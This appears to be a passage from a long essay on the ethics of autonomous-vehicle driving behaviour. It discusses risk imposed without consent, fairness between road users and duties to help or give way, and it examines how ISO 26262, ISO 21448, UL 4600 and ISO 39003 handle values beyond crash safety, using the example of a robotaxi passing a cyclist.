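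The wider meaning of "safe" could also make additional deaths harder to see. Suppose engineers offer a second planner that would lead to 66 deaths a year, 48 of them occupants and 18 pedestrians. With a cap of 20 pedestrian deaths, only this planner would be acceptably safe, although it would kill six more people a year than the first. It may still be the right choice, but the public should be told about the six additional deaths, which are difficult to explain if "safe" already means "fair". It is clearer to use "safe" only for protection from injury and to argue for the other duties under their own names. Koopman and Widen offer their definitions as the start of a discussion.

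### What specialists think an AV should consider

Specialists in automated driving consider more than crashes when they discuss how a vehicle should behave. Suryana and colleagues approached 35 of them for the study that included the cyclist and the double yellow lines. The 18 who agreed to an interview were 12 academics and 6 people from industry, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom. Their fields included motion planning, traffic psychology, ethics and law.

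The experts first answered open questions about what an AV should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and gave their own examples, such as merging, pedestrian zones and places with a blocked view. They then watched the cyclist video, the only scenario they all discussed.

The researchers sorted the reasons respondents gave in the open questions into 13 categories. Ten cover safety, traffic law, fairness, socially acceptable driving, local customs, communication with other road users, efficiency, comfort, public acceptance and the environment. The other three concern monitoring the road and sharing control with a human driver.

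The experts consistently put safety first and treated obeying the law as conditional. One expert thought an AV should break the speed limit to match surrounding traffic when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous. But the same expert wanted AVs to obey the rules at roundabouts where human drivers routinely ignore them.

The experts all put safety first but still disagreed about the cyclist, because one saw the risk in overtaking and another in disrupting the traffic. The researchers had asked what the road users in the video would do next, so the experts who said what the autonomous vehicle *should* do were volunteering a moral view.

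A reason to do something is weaker than a duty to do it. A passenger's comfort is a good reason to brake smoothly, but it gives the passenger no claim against a cyclist. To show that a company owes people something beyond safety, one has to explain why they are entitled to it and answer the obvious objections.

### Risk without consent

Pedestrians and cyclists never agreed to share the street with AVs, and a passenger's consent to the risks does not give them a say. Menon argues in *A White Paper Discussing Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles* that even passengers can hardly give meaningful consent, because they are unlikely to know how the vehicle trades one risk against another.

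Taken strictly, a duty never to impose risk without consent would also forbid human driving, including buses and ambulances. Human drivers can partly defend the risks they impose, because most people in traffic impose risks on one another and most of them benefit from being allowed to do so. That defence is weaker when the person at risk is a child or someone too poor to take a taxi.

Menon compares the introduction of AVs to a vaccination programme, which lowers the overall risk from disease but harms some medically vulnerable people. Societies accept such programmes, but doctors try to identify and exempt the people a vaccine would endanger. A taxi company cannot exempt pedestrians from traffic, but it can keep its AVs away from a school gate when lessons end.

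The objection still leaves companies with a more modest duty. A company should impose risk on others only when the benefit is substantial, keep that risk low, and let a public body judge whether the benefit justifies the risk. Passing someone closely to save a passenger half a minute does not meet even this standard.

### Fairness between groups

Some people may face more risk because of how the technology works. Menon gives the example of pedestrians whose characteristics cause a vehicle's sensors to miss them. Their risk could rise through no fault of their own, even as the average risk fell. One expert whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed objected to offering safety features only in expensive models, and another feared that lanes reserved for AVs would shut out people who cannot afford one.

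A critic could reply that today's roads are not fair either. If a regulator rejected the fleet in the table to protect pedestrians, 50 more vehicle occupants would die each year so that 10 pedestrians could live. Nobody chose the present distribution of deaths on principle, so it is odd to preserve it when that means more deaths overall.

This is a strong reply if the only choice is between that fleet and no fleet, but there are usually other options. Engineers can retrain the perception software on the people it misses or make the vehicle slow down near crossings, and some have designed algorithms that distribute risk among road users. Fairness therefore requires a company to check its crash figures for each group and remove the extra risk where it reasonably can. If extra risk remains, a public authority should review the figures for each group and decide whether the gain to others justifies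 that risk.

### Helping someone the vehicle did not endanger

A driverless taxi comes upon a cyclist lying in the road late at night. Another car has hit her and driven off. The taxi's planner finds enough room to go around her, and the taxi continues to its destination. Its crash record is unchanged because it hit nobody.

Many moral philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. Someone who pushes a stranger into a river does harm, while someone who walks past as the stranger drowns allows it. On the usual view, the duty not to do harm is stricter. A person may not push one stranger in to save two others. They must avoid doing harm even if that takes a great personal sacrifice, but they have to rescue people only when the sacrifice is modest. Many consequentialists reject the distinction because the stranger dies in both cases. Both sides can agree that it is wrong to walk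 past a drowning stranger when one could easily throw them a rope.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm affects how much a taxi company owes the injured cyclist. If allowing harm were as bad as doing it, the company would owe her as much as it owes the people its taxis might hit, and perhaps should send empty taxis out to search for casualties. If allowing harm is less serious, the company has to help only when the burden is fairly small. Although a taxi cannot give first aid, it can stop at a safe distance, switch on its hazard lights and alert a remote supervisor, who can call an ambulance. This delays the passenger by a few minutes and requires one phone call from the company, so even the weaker duty requires it.

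One practical objection is that the software may mistake bags of rubbish for people and flood the emergency services with false alarms. Another is that the taxi may strand a passenger somewhere dangerous. A supervisor could prevent much of this by checking the camera before calling and by letting the taxi move on if the passenger is at risk.

The company may also be doing more than allowing harm. Suppose ten cars an hour use the road and every human driver would stop. The cyclist waits six minutes for help on average. If taxis that never stop replace half the cars, she waits twelve. Not every human driver would stop, so the real figures would differ, but the added wait would grow as taxis replaced more of the cars. The company would have taken away help that she would otherwise have had, which is closer to removing a lifebelt from a riverbank than to walking past someone who is drowning.

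A vehicle can also worsen an accident it did not start. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that braked hard but struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. After stopping, it lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath. The duty to locate an injured person before moving off is a duty not to do harm, so it is stricter than a duty to help.

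### Giving way to emergency crews

Robotaxis have obstructed San Francisco's emergency crews. Some stopped in the road because their software could not handle a situation safely, which reduced their own risk of crashing but could delay a fire engine. Others drove into emergency scenes, and one dragged yellow barrier tape and fallen power lines down the street. Koopman and Widen say that nobody has definitively shown that the obstruction harmed anyone, but it delayed crews and distracted them from the emergency.

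Drivers must give way to an ambulance because someone at the other end of its journey may be dying. People who think safety is enough can reasonably count this duty as part of safety. But they can then no longer judge safety by crash rates alone, because blocking an ambulance does not count as a crash.

Koopman and Widen doubt that a vehicle's designers can foresee every effect of this sort, so they suggest simple rules. When a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, the AV should leave the traffic lane, whatever collision risk its software estimates. It might also avoid any street where another robotaxi is already stuck. Such rules will sometimes be wrong. For example, if the only space to pull into is a cycle lane with a cyclist in it, the AV should wait until the cyclist has passed.

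### Honesty and explanation

Outsiders can judge a company's safety claims only if the company is honest about its record. They cannot calculate its crash rate, for example, without knowing its mileage. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers because other companies publish few or no mileage figures, and no national rule requires them to. Menon warns that companies that treat safety as a competitive advantage may also keep known problems secret.

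People also need information before they can object to a company's priorities. The cyclists who complained knew how a close pass felt, but could not know how the planner weighed their comfort against half a minute of a passenger's time. Menon recommends that developers openly state the ethical assumptions behind a vehicle's behaviour. A company worried that rivals would copy its work can still publish its minimum passing gap, and its reasons for choosing it, without publishing its code. A few pedestrians might step out in front of a taxi if they knew it would always stop for them, but that is a poor reason to withhold the information from everyone else.

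A vehicle's movements can mislead people as well. One expert in the cyclist study pointed out that pedestrians may take a slowing vehicle as an invitation to cross. If the vehicle slows for another reason and then speeds up, a person may already have stepped into the road. Designers therefore have a duty to make a vehicle's movements reliably show what it will do next.

### Courtesy

Human drivers often let others out of side streets, and Menon notes that road planners may rely on this custom. Autonomous vehicles that never let others out could leave cars queuing at the junction. According to eWeek, Waymo's cars were once known for excessive politeness but now reportedly drive in a more "confidently assertive" way in cities such as San Francisco. Some road users may welcome the change. One expert in the cyclist study warned that needless stops and excessive yielding disrupt traffic and frustrate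 other drivers.

Courtesy seems optional. A driver who takes her right of way wrongs nobody, and letting a car out of a side street delays the cars behind her. Customs also differ, so a gesture that people expect in one town may confuse people in another.

If thousands of taxis in a fleet take the gaps that other drivers leave but never leave any themselves, their passengers benefit from a custom that everyone else has to maintain, which is different from one driver failing to give way when in a hurry one morning. The company running the fleet therefore owes it to other road users to have its taxis give way their fair share of the time, although no particular driver can demand a gap on a particular day.

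The company owes every cyclist enough room. Whenever one of its taxis comes up behind her, it should either leave a wide gap as it passes or wait behind her at a comfortable distance.

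## What the automotive safety standards assess and what they leave out

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, covers faults. Engineers use it to work out what could happen if the steering, brakes or software stopped behaving as designed, and how much effort to put into preventing each fault. It does not specify how much room a company's taxis should leave cyclists. If a taxi passes too closely because its makers chose a narrow gap, that is not a fault under the standard, because the taxi is behaving as designed.

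The current edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, which deals with software, dates from 2018 and passed a review in 2024. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) still treats the 2018 edition as the baseline for production vehicles.

### How engineers rate a hazard

Engineers first describe the system they are developing. They then list its possible malfunctions and the driving situations in which each would be dangerous, and give each combination of malfunction and situation three ratings. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the classes used for these ratings.

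| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
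| 4 | | High probability | |

Exposure is the likelihood of the driving situation, such as passing a cyclist, and not of the fault itself.

Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the most stringent. Lesser hazards are labelled QM, for quality management, which means the company's ordinary quality controls are enough. Engineers look the level up in a table, but for classes 1 and above they could add the three numbers instead. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A and anything lower means QM, which covers half of the table's 36 combinations.

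Suppose a fault could make the steering motor turn a passing car towards a cyclist. The car might kill her, so the severity is S3. Cars in towns pass cyclists all the time, so the exposure is E4. If the motor is too strong for the driver to resist, the controllability is C3, and the hazard gets level D. With a weaker motor that drivers can normally resist, the controllability is C2 and the level drops to C.

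Engineers write a safety goal for the hazard, for example that the motor must never steer without a command. They assign the hazard's level to the goal and to the requirements they derive from it. A higher level calls for more rigorous development and more independent checking.

### What the ratings leave out

The steering fault would get level D whether it threatened the cyclist or the car's own passenger. Engineers estimate the extent of harm to "one or more individuals", but don't have to record who those individuals are, whether they agreed to the risk or whether they get anything in return. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that an assessment of someone's exposure to risk should consider their vulnerability, whether they take the risk voluntarily and whether they consent to it. People do judge risks this way. *Risk-based Decision-making Fallacies*,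 by Johnsen, Dodig Crnkovic and colleagues, points out that society accepts a risk of injury in professional boxing that it would never accept on public transport.

In assessing faults, the standards are morally right to ignore the victim's identity, because a fault that could kill someone deserves the same care whoever it might kill. It would be wrong, for example, to fit a car with worse brakes because its passengers had agreed to ride.

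The exposure rating treats people less equally. A fault might stop a reversing sensor from registering anyone below a certain height, which would endanger wheelchair users. If the analyst describes the situation as "wheelchair user behind the vehicle" and rates it E2 because it is uncommon, this deadly and uncontrollable fault gets level B. The same fault gets level D if the analyst describes the situation as "pedestrian behind the vehicle" and rates it E4. Putting most effort into common situations is sensible, but people who are rarely behind a vehicle may then be less protected when they are there.

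The standards define harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, so a cyclist who is badly frightened but physically unhurt doesn't count as harmed unless the fright damages her health. Johnsen and colleagues, however, argue that fear of an unlikely accident may be as harmful as the accident.

Even the cyclist's broken wrist falls outside ISO 26262, because nothing in the taxi malfunctioned. The vocabulary in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) limits the standard to "possible hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of safety-related systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which contains the hazard analysis, adds that it "does not address the nominal performance" of those systems, or how well they work when nothing has broken.

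### Controllability without a driver

A level 4 taxi has no driver to hold the steering wheel against a faulty motor. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) quote the standard as defining controllability by the timely reactions "of the driver", and conclude that engineers cannot apply this definition directly at levels 4 and 5. ISO's vocabulary refers more broadly to "the timely reactions of the persons involved", who, according to a note, can include passengers and people near the vehicle.

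An analyst can therefore still rate a driverless taxi in one of two ways. The cautious way is to assume that nobody can help and rate every hazard C3. The fault would then stay at level D even with the weaker steering motor. Abbaspour and colleagues expect some systems to move to higher levels for this reason as automation increases.

The analyst could instead count the cyclist's own reactions. If cyclists can normally brake or swerve in time, the analyst could choose C2, and the company could do less work on the steering because cyclists are expected to avoid the collision. Counting a driver's reactions is easier to defend, since the driver chose to drive and has the controls, whereas the cyclist accepted no such role. A rating based on what most cyclists can do is also a poor guide to what a child or someone with poor balance can do. The fair rule would be to count only the reactions of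 people who have agreed to supervise the vehicle. A level 4 taxi has no such person, so the hazard would be rated C3.

Shinde and colleagues, half of whom work for the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics, propose two measures to supplement controllability. One of them, transferability, describes how reliably a vehicle can switch from its main driving software to a backup and reach a safe state before a fault causes harm. The classes run from T0, the best, to T3, and engineers compare the class claimed for the design with the class the evidence supports in a particular setting. Suppose a company claims T1 for its taxi because the taxi can pull over after a fault. On a street lined with parked cars, it can only stop in its lane, which might be T2. Because of this one-class gap, the company would have to qualify its claim, test further or keep the taxi off such streets.

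The other measure, predictability, describes how well road users can anticipate the vehicle's next movement before they have to commit to their own. Engineers would compare the vehicle's movements with what pedestrians, cyclists, car drivers and truck drivers each expect. A manoeuvre that is clear to a truck driver but confusing to a cyclist would then show up as a problem.

This would be real progress for cyclists, and it would help a company meet its duty not to mislead people by the way its vehicles move. But a taxi that always leaves cyclists the same tiny gap is still predictable, so the proposal improves the safety analysis without helping anyone decide how much room a cyclist deserves. Shinde and colleagues say that companies must calibrate the thresholds for transferability to "stakeholder risk tolerance" and other factors, which raises the question of whether cyclists are among the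 stakeholders.

### "Valid societal moral concepts"

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and its definition of unreasonable risk refers to morality. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) and Koopman and Widen both quote that definition, which describes an unreasonable risk as one "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts".

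As the standard is written, then, calling a vehicle safe requires a moral judgement. However, Johnsen and colleagues examined the first edition and found "no further elaboration" of what the phrase means, apart from a definition of risk. The 2018 vocabulary uses "unreasonable risk" again in technical definitions, such as that of an ASIL, which specifies the measures engineers must apply to avoid unreasonable risk. In Part 3, engineers describe the system, rate its hazards and set safety goals, but none of the clause headings concerns how to find out what society accepts or who is entitled to say.

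Koopman and Widen describe how, in practice, carmakers identify hazards, reduce the risk from each one and then regard the vehicle as safe. The standard does not explicitly require them to add up the risk from the vehicle as a whole, let alone check how that risk falls on different people.

"Valid" could mean "current", which engineers would need a survey to establish, or "justified", which would require an argument. Johnsen and colleagues lean towards the survey. They think majority rule is the moral way for a public to judge risk, provided that the majority understands the risk accurately, which they doubt is common. Another problem with majority rule is that if most people ride in cars, they could vote to accept a risk that falls mainly on pedestrians.

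ISO 26262 comes closer to a usable ethical requirement in its rules for managing a company, which set duties for people rather than properties for components such as steering motors. According to Johnsen and colleagues, an organisation must "create, foster, and sustain a safety culture". The standard's examples of a good safety culture include traceable accountability, penalties for people who take dangerous shortcuts and encouragement for anyone who reports a problem. A company that took these duties seriously would be less likely to ignore cyclists' complaints, although the standard's aim is still to prevent faults.

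### Standards for systems that work as designed

ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. For example, a camera may be unable to see into low sun, or the specification may lack a rule for wet roads. According to Koopman and Widen, the standard adopts ISO 26262's definitions of risk and safety, so it also leaves the same moral concepts undefined.

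The cyclist's fall is the kind of case ISO 21448 covers. The taxi kept the gap its designers had specified, but the specification did not allow for a startled cyclist on a wet street. A company that applied the standard thoroughly would have to consider her broken wrist, but not her fright if she had stayed upright, because harm still means injury.

The company would then have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles that ISO 21448 offers as a basis for this decision:

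- *Globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB) requires the new system to be at least as good overall as what it replaces.
- Positive risk balance requires the benefit to safety to outweigh any new risks.
- "As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) requires developers to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would be out of proportion to the effort.
- Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM) limits the risk to an individual by comparing it with the lowest natural death rate in the population.

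These are moral positions, though they look like engineering criteria. The invented fleet, which cuts yearly deaths from 100 to 60 while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30, satisfies GAMAB and has a positive risk balance. Under ALARP, its makers would also have to protect pedestrians better if they could do so at reasonable cost. MEM would cap the risk to each pedestrian, but the cap might be well above the present risk. None of the four compares what one group gains with what another loses, so a company could meet any of them without considering whether the risk is fairly shared.

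Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm want companies to evaluate safety more broadly. They dispute the common belief that a component rated QM cannot be dangerous. In their example, perception software wrongly reports that a road is suitable for hands-off driving, and the driver-assistance feature switches on. They rate this failure QM under ISO 26262 because the driver is still responsible for the car, but S2 and C2 under SOTIF, which calls for a closer look at the remaining risk.

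They then assume, for illustration, that the risk exceeds the acceptable limit, and add a requirement that several kinds of sensor confirm the car's position. The example shows that two standards can both miss a hazard, but not how often this happens. "Holistic" in their title means combining the analyses of faults, performance limits and AI. The proposal could prevent injuries from hazards that a narrower analysis would miss, but it does not address consent or fairness.

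UL 4600, a US standard written for autonomous vehicles, defines loss more broadly. Koopman and Widen report that it includes damage to property and the environment and harm to animals, and that it strongly recommends adding up all the risks from a vehicle. Whoever writes the safety case defines what level of risk is acceptable. A company could therefore set a limit on the risk to cyclists and argue that its taxis stay within it, or it could limit only total deaths and never mention cyclists' share of them. The standard's long lists of prompts push companies to consider unusual road conditions, which should make some omissions harder to defend.

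ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on level 3 and level 4 automated driving systems. According to ISO's summary, it covers their design, their testing and what companies do after putting them on the road. Its scope statement bases the approach on "top-level safety objectives" and on safety principles drawn from publications around the world. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as extending ISO 26262 to vehicles in which no driver can step in when something fails.

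The other document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), concerns "undesired safety-related behaviour at the vehicle level" in vehicles that use AI. It describes properties of AI systems that a company can use to support a claim that its vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, with a focus on machine learning. Chen and colleagues note that it includes checks on the quality and coverage of training data. Such checks could do more for fairness than a general statement of values. If a data set contains few people in wheelchairs, an engineer checking for gaps may find and fix this one before the software misses someone. But the engineer would be correcting a safety problem, and if the software met its overall detection target, a company might still be able to argue that the vehicle is safe despite worse results for wheelchair users.

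Both documents state their purpose in terms of safety. They may still contain useful provisions for pedestrians or cyclists, since protecting people outside the vehicle is part of safety. But someone who wants a company to share risk fairly has to argue for this on other grounds. ISO has already marked both documents for revision, which is an opportunity to make that argument.

### The next edition of ISO 26262

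ISO is also preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. On 14 October 2026 it opened 12-week ballots on drafts of Part 8 (supporting processes) and Part 10 (guidelines). The draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* still covers only malfunctions and excludes nominal performance. The working draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, on which comments closed in March 2026, has the same scope as the 2018 vocabulary.

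The changes specialists have discussed are technical. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) mentions updates for AI and gives 2027 as the earliest likely publication date. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025) raises the question of how companies should handle conflicts between ISO 26262 and the standards on SOTIF and cybersecurity, and how they can safely use complex existing software such as Linux. DIN's *Road vehicles* lists a new title for Part 3, "Product development at the item level", in place of "Concept phase". The committee could still clarify "valid societal moral concepts" before publication. With the scope unchanged, however, a passing gap that works as designed would remain outside the standard.

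### Whether ethics belongs in a technical standard

Many engineers would say that these omissions are deliberate and right, because a committee of electronics specialists has no mandate to decide how much risk a cyclist should bear for a passenger's convenience. ISO publishes an International Standard if at least 75% of the national bodies that vote approve it, but the public doesn't elect those bodies. People who want a different balance between cyclists and passengers, they would say, should take it up with their legislators.

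When a standard leaves out a decision, it more often falls to someone in the company than to a legislature. An analyst decides whether to count the cyclist's reactions, or a manager chooses between positive risk balance and a stricter criterion. A committee can still respect the limits of its mandate by requiring companies to disclose these choices. Johnsen and colleagues propose that companies should state and justify every remaining risk, and have a plan for continuing to reduce it. Some companies would claim for every risk that further reduction was too expensive. But a regulator could then ask for the figures, which is difficult when nobody has recorded that there was a choice.

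Another argument is that values differ between countries, so a single worldwide rule would be wrong somewhere. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) exclude the question of what makes a decision "good" from their work on certification, partly because cultures answer it differently. They report that German law at the time did not allow drivers to break the speed limit even in life-threatening situations, but one expert in the cyclist study thought AVs should sometimes exceed the limit.

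Given this kind of disagreement, standards should still cover these values but let each country set them. For example, a standard could require every company to set a minimum passing gap for each place where its vehicles drive, give its reasons and show that the vehicles keep to it. Each country would decide how wide the gap must be. ISO 39003, on the ethics of automated driving, shows that an international text is possible despite such disagreement.

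The objection that auditors cannot check vague clauses is stronger. A requirement to "respect human dignity" would probably produce a page of fine words from every manufacturer. Auditors cannot measure whether a taxi is considerate, but they can measure whether it left a 1.5-metre gap and whether its software fails to detect wheelchair users more often than other pedestrians. They already assess safety culture, which is just as hard to define, by looking for evidence such as written rules and competent staff. If a company cannot turn a duty into anything that leaves evidence, the duty belongs in its code of conduct rather than in a technical standard.

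Adding consent or fairness as a fourth rating beside severity, exposure and controllability would also be a mistake. The ratings determine how carefully engineers guard against faults, and nobody should get less protection from a steering failure because they accepted the risk. The moral questions fit better when a company decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. The third edition could require the company to state then whose moral concepts it relied on and how it found out what they were.

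## ISO 39003 and the path from values to driving rules

ISO 39003, published in July 2023, is the main exception to the rule that automotive standards leave ethics out. ISO noted in the introduction that no International Standards addressed "driving policy and ethical behaviour", although a few covered AV engineering. ISO 39003 also covers the fright caused by a close pass, which the safety standards ignore, but it does not require anyone to address it.

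### What the standard covers

ISO 39003 applies only to level 5 vehicles, so it does not cover level 4 taxis, which serve only certain areas. A company that operates level 4 taxis can still use its ideas, because a cyclist's objection to a close pass does not depend on whether the taxi can also drive elsewhere.

The standard offers guidance on what designers should consider. Under its scope clause, it sets no requirements for the outcomes of ethical decisions and gives no guidance on methodology. Companies can "choose to self-certify" against it, declaring for themselves that they have addressed the ethical considerations.

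The committee that wrote ISO 39003 had hoped to do more. Dorn, who joined it as a researcher from Cranfield University, lists its aims in *Case Study 3* as a methodology for identifying and evaluating ethical aspects, the aspects themselves, and the possible outcomes of decisions. The committee went through nine working drafts between October 2019 and January 2022, yet the published scope excludes both methodology and outcomes. ISO also softened the wording late in the process. In the 2022 draft, users "must decide" which values and principles to apply, but in the final text they "may decide".

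The disclaimers are hard to reconcile with the contents, which include a method for testing rules and more than a dozen example rules. The document is best read as letting companies adopt, change or ignore any of this material. ISO describes the document as a framework for developing a standard, so someone would still have to write a standard with firm requirements.

### From purpose to principles

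The framework starts with a purpose, which is to make road traffic safer for everyone. Below the purpose are seven values, which ISO adapted from those of the United Nations and ranked:

1. Human dignity
2. Freedom of mobility and making decisions
3. Equity and fairness
4. Social progress
5. Security and safety
6. Privacy, intimacy and human decision-making autonomy
7. Sustainability and a proper balance between people, technology and the environment

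Oddly, safety is the purpose of the framework but only fifth among its values, and ISO does not explain how to use the ranking. If a higher value always took priority, a passenger's freedom of movement would outweigh a cyclist's safety, and the taxi could squeeze past her. ISO clearly doesn't intend this, because it recommends staying in lane when a pass looks doubtful, even if the journey takes longer. Companies would do better to treat the values as a list of things to consider than as a way of settling conflicts.

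Eleven principles give more detailed guidance. ISO took five of them from medical ethics and AI ethics: autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence, explicability and justice.

| Principle | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| P1 Transitoriness, reverence and sustainability | Slow a little at an unsignalled crossing, even when nobody is there |
| P2 Reciprocity and caring | Don't keep a car waiting 20 minutes in a side road because that suits the network |
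| P3 Cooperation and coordination | Don't compete with other road users or exploit them |
| P4 Human autonomy | Make people aware of the risks and leave passengers meaningful choices |
| P5 Equity and fairness | Don't discriminate against groups because of personal characteristics |
| P6 Non-maleficence | If a manoeuvre might harm someone, it is better to do nothing |
| P7 Non-transgression and no coercion | Don't take another road user's space, or appear to |
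| P8 Respect for intimacy | Keep only the data needed to investigate crashes and make the technology safer |
| P9 Beneficence | Help other vehicles and the flow of traffic, even at some cost to one's own progress |
| P10 Explicability | Make the vehicle's behaviour understandable to its occupants and other road users |
| P11 Justice and responsibility | Don't pursue the vehicle's own goals at the expense of other people or the environment |

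The cyclist has most to gain from P7, under which a vehicle should avoid or minimise conduct that other road users may perceive as a transgression, even if the conduct is legal. Elsewhere ISO recommends keeping a gap at the vehicle's sides that other road users find acceptable as well as safe, and objects to creeping into the space in which a pedestrian or cyclist feels secure. A company that followed this guidance could not defend the close pass by saying that the gap was lawful and the taxi touched nobody.

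ISO 39003 does not give a passing distance, and cyclists differ in what they find acceptable. The company would have to find out what they accept, perhaps by asking cyclists of different ages to rate passes at several distances and speeds. It would also have to deal with conflicts between principles. For example, waiting behind the cyclist respects her space but holds up the cars behind, and under P9, the vehicle should support their progress.

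### Maxims and the eight checks

ISO uses maxims, which are general rules of action, to bring the principles closer to actual driving. It takes the idea from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on maxims they could want everyone to follow. A maxim consists of a condition, an action and a purpose. In Kant's example, someone who needs money (the condition) borrows it by promising to repay it, knowing he can't (the action), in order to get cash (the purpose). If everyone did this, nobody would lend, so the maxim would destroy the practice it relies on.

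One of ISO's traffic examples is a driver who pushes into a queue. The action is getting ahead of another car. The condition is that this is safe, assuming that the other driver takes fright and yields. The purpose is to arrive as soon as possible. ISO uses the example to show how a maxim can exploit people who follow the rules, but does not take it through the eight checks it recommends. The results would be roughly as follows:

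1. *Does the maxim undermine something it depends on?* Yes. Pushing in works only while other drivers keep their places, and if everyone did it there would be no queue.
2. *Does it take advantage of other people's normal, predictable behaviour?* Yes. It counts on the other driver braking.
3. *If everyone followed it, would the roads become lawless or unpleasant?* Yes. Every queue would turn into a contest of nerve.
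4. *Does it contradict another maxim?* Yes. ISO's other maxims include avoiding conflict and minimising one's impact on other road users.
5. *Does it contradict the values or principles?* Yes. P7 rules out cutting into a queue.
6. *What would happen if it were a law that bound everyone in every foreseeable situation?* Two vehicles could each expect the other to yield, and collide.
7. *Would the driver accept it after changing places with the person affected?* Probably not, since a driver in such a hurry would hate to lose time to someone else.
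8. *Does it reflect the values of responsible and considerate people?* No.

The maxim fails all eight checks, but most people would have rejected it without them. Several of the checks are versions of the same question, what would happen if everyone did the same, so the failures are not eight separate pieces of evidence.

The close pass is a harder case. Suppose the company's maxim is to pass a cyclist whenever the legal gap is available, to save the passenger time. If every vehicle did this, people could still cycle and drivers could still overtake, so the maxim does not undermine itself, though it relies on the cyclist riding in a straight line. The size of the gap determines whether the maxim would make the roads unpleasant and whether the passenger would accept it if she were on the bicycle. Almost everyone would reject 50 centimetres, and most people would probably accept two metres.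 The checks are useful because they make designers consider the pass from the cyclist's position, but designers cannot use them to determine whether 1.2 metres is enough.

The results also depend on how someone words the maxim, a long-standing objection to Kant's method. "Force your way into a roundabout to save time" would fail, but "Edge into a congested roundabout after waiting more than five minutes" might pass, and ISO gives the second case as an example of an acceptable exception. It concedes that traffic at some congested roundabouts could hardly flow if AVs never violated a maxim. It also suggests that a vehicle that has cut in front of someone could make amends by letting that driver go ahead after the roundabout.

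Circumstances matter morally, so a maxim should be able to mention them. But a company could keep adding conditions until the manoeuvre it wanted passed all eight checks. An assessor could guard against this by counting how often the vehicles use each exception. An exception has become normal driving if, for example, a taxi edges in at half the roundabouts it meets.

### Turning a maxim into something software can test

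The last step is the driving action policy, which ISO defines as an "algorithmic statement that is evaluated TRUE before an action is taken". The planner proposes a manoeuvre, and the vehicle carries it out only if the software finds that the statement is true. For the taxi, the statement might be "the predicted gap to the cyclist is at least 1.5 metres throughout the pass". If the software predicts that the gap will shrink to 1.3 metres, the statement is false and the taxi waits.

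Few of ISO's own examples are this precise. Under policy DR8-a, the vehicle should show respect for everyone and everything it meets on the road, and communicate with them. Software cannot evaluate that as true or false until someone decides what counts as respect. Charisi and colleagues write, "Prescriptions of good behaviour suffice for people, for machines we need algorithms." They add that programmers can implement a general ethical term only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. ISO mostly leaves the choice of interpretation to the manufacturer.

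The policies on changing lanes are closer to usable rules. The strict version allows a lane change only into an empty slot and only if the change has no dangerous consequences. A looser version allows a move into a partly empty slot when the strict rule is not feasible. But the published text still contains the note "need criteria when DR6 is permissible", which looks like a drafter's reminder to define when the looser rule applies. It also has two policies numbered DR10 and no maxim numbered M4. These slips are a nuisance to an engineer who has to record which rule each piece of software implements.

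A later clause gives more practical guidance on constructing rules. ISO recommends "bright lines", which make it obvious whether a vehicle has obeyed a rule. A precautionary rule keeps the vehicle well away from breaking a more important rule. A disabling rule removes the opportunity to break it, for example by forbidding left turns across oncoming traffic and having the vehicle make a series of right turns instead.

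A taxi company could use all of these to protect cyclists. It could set a bright line at 1.5 metres, start a pass only when two metres are available, so that a wobble does not take the taxi over the line, and avoid streets too narrow for either distance. An outsider with a measuring device and a map could check each rule. The distances would have to come from research with cyclists or from a regulator, because ISO's chain of values, principles and maxims gives reasons for leaving room but no number.

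### Yielding, helping and making way

Under ISO's policies on conflict, the vehicle should give way generously. It should avoid foreseeable conflicts, if necessary by changing its route. If another road user is about to take a place that is rightfully the vehicle's, the vehicle should let them. If it can't do so at once, because of a lorry in the next lane, for instance, it should signal that it intends to. If it can't get out of the way at all, it should slow down to reduce a possible impact. If nobody clearly has priority, it should negotiate as if it did not know which side of the bargain it would end up on.

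People can easily exploit a vehicle that always yields. ISO predicts that pedestrians in busy places will soon learn that "playing the chicken game is a sure winner", but it offers no solution. It also doesn't want vehicles to yield indefinitely, and objects to leaving a car waiting in a side road for 20 minutes. The five-minute wait at the roundabout is the closest it comes to setting a limit.

ISO also suggests that an AV attempt at least one kind act on each trip, such as supporting another road user's journey. Such acts would be easy to count, but a quota could encourage pointless gestures that confuse other drivers.

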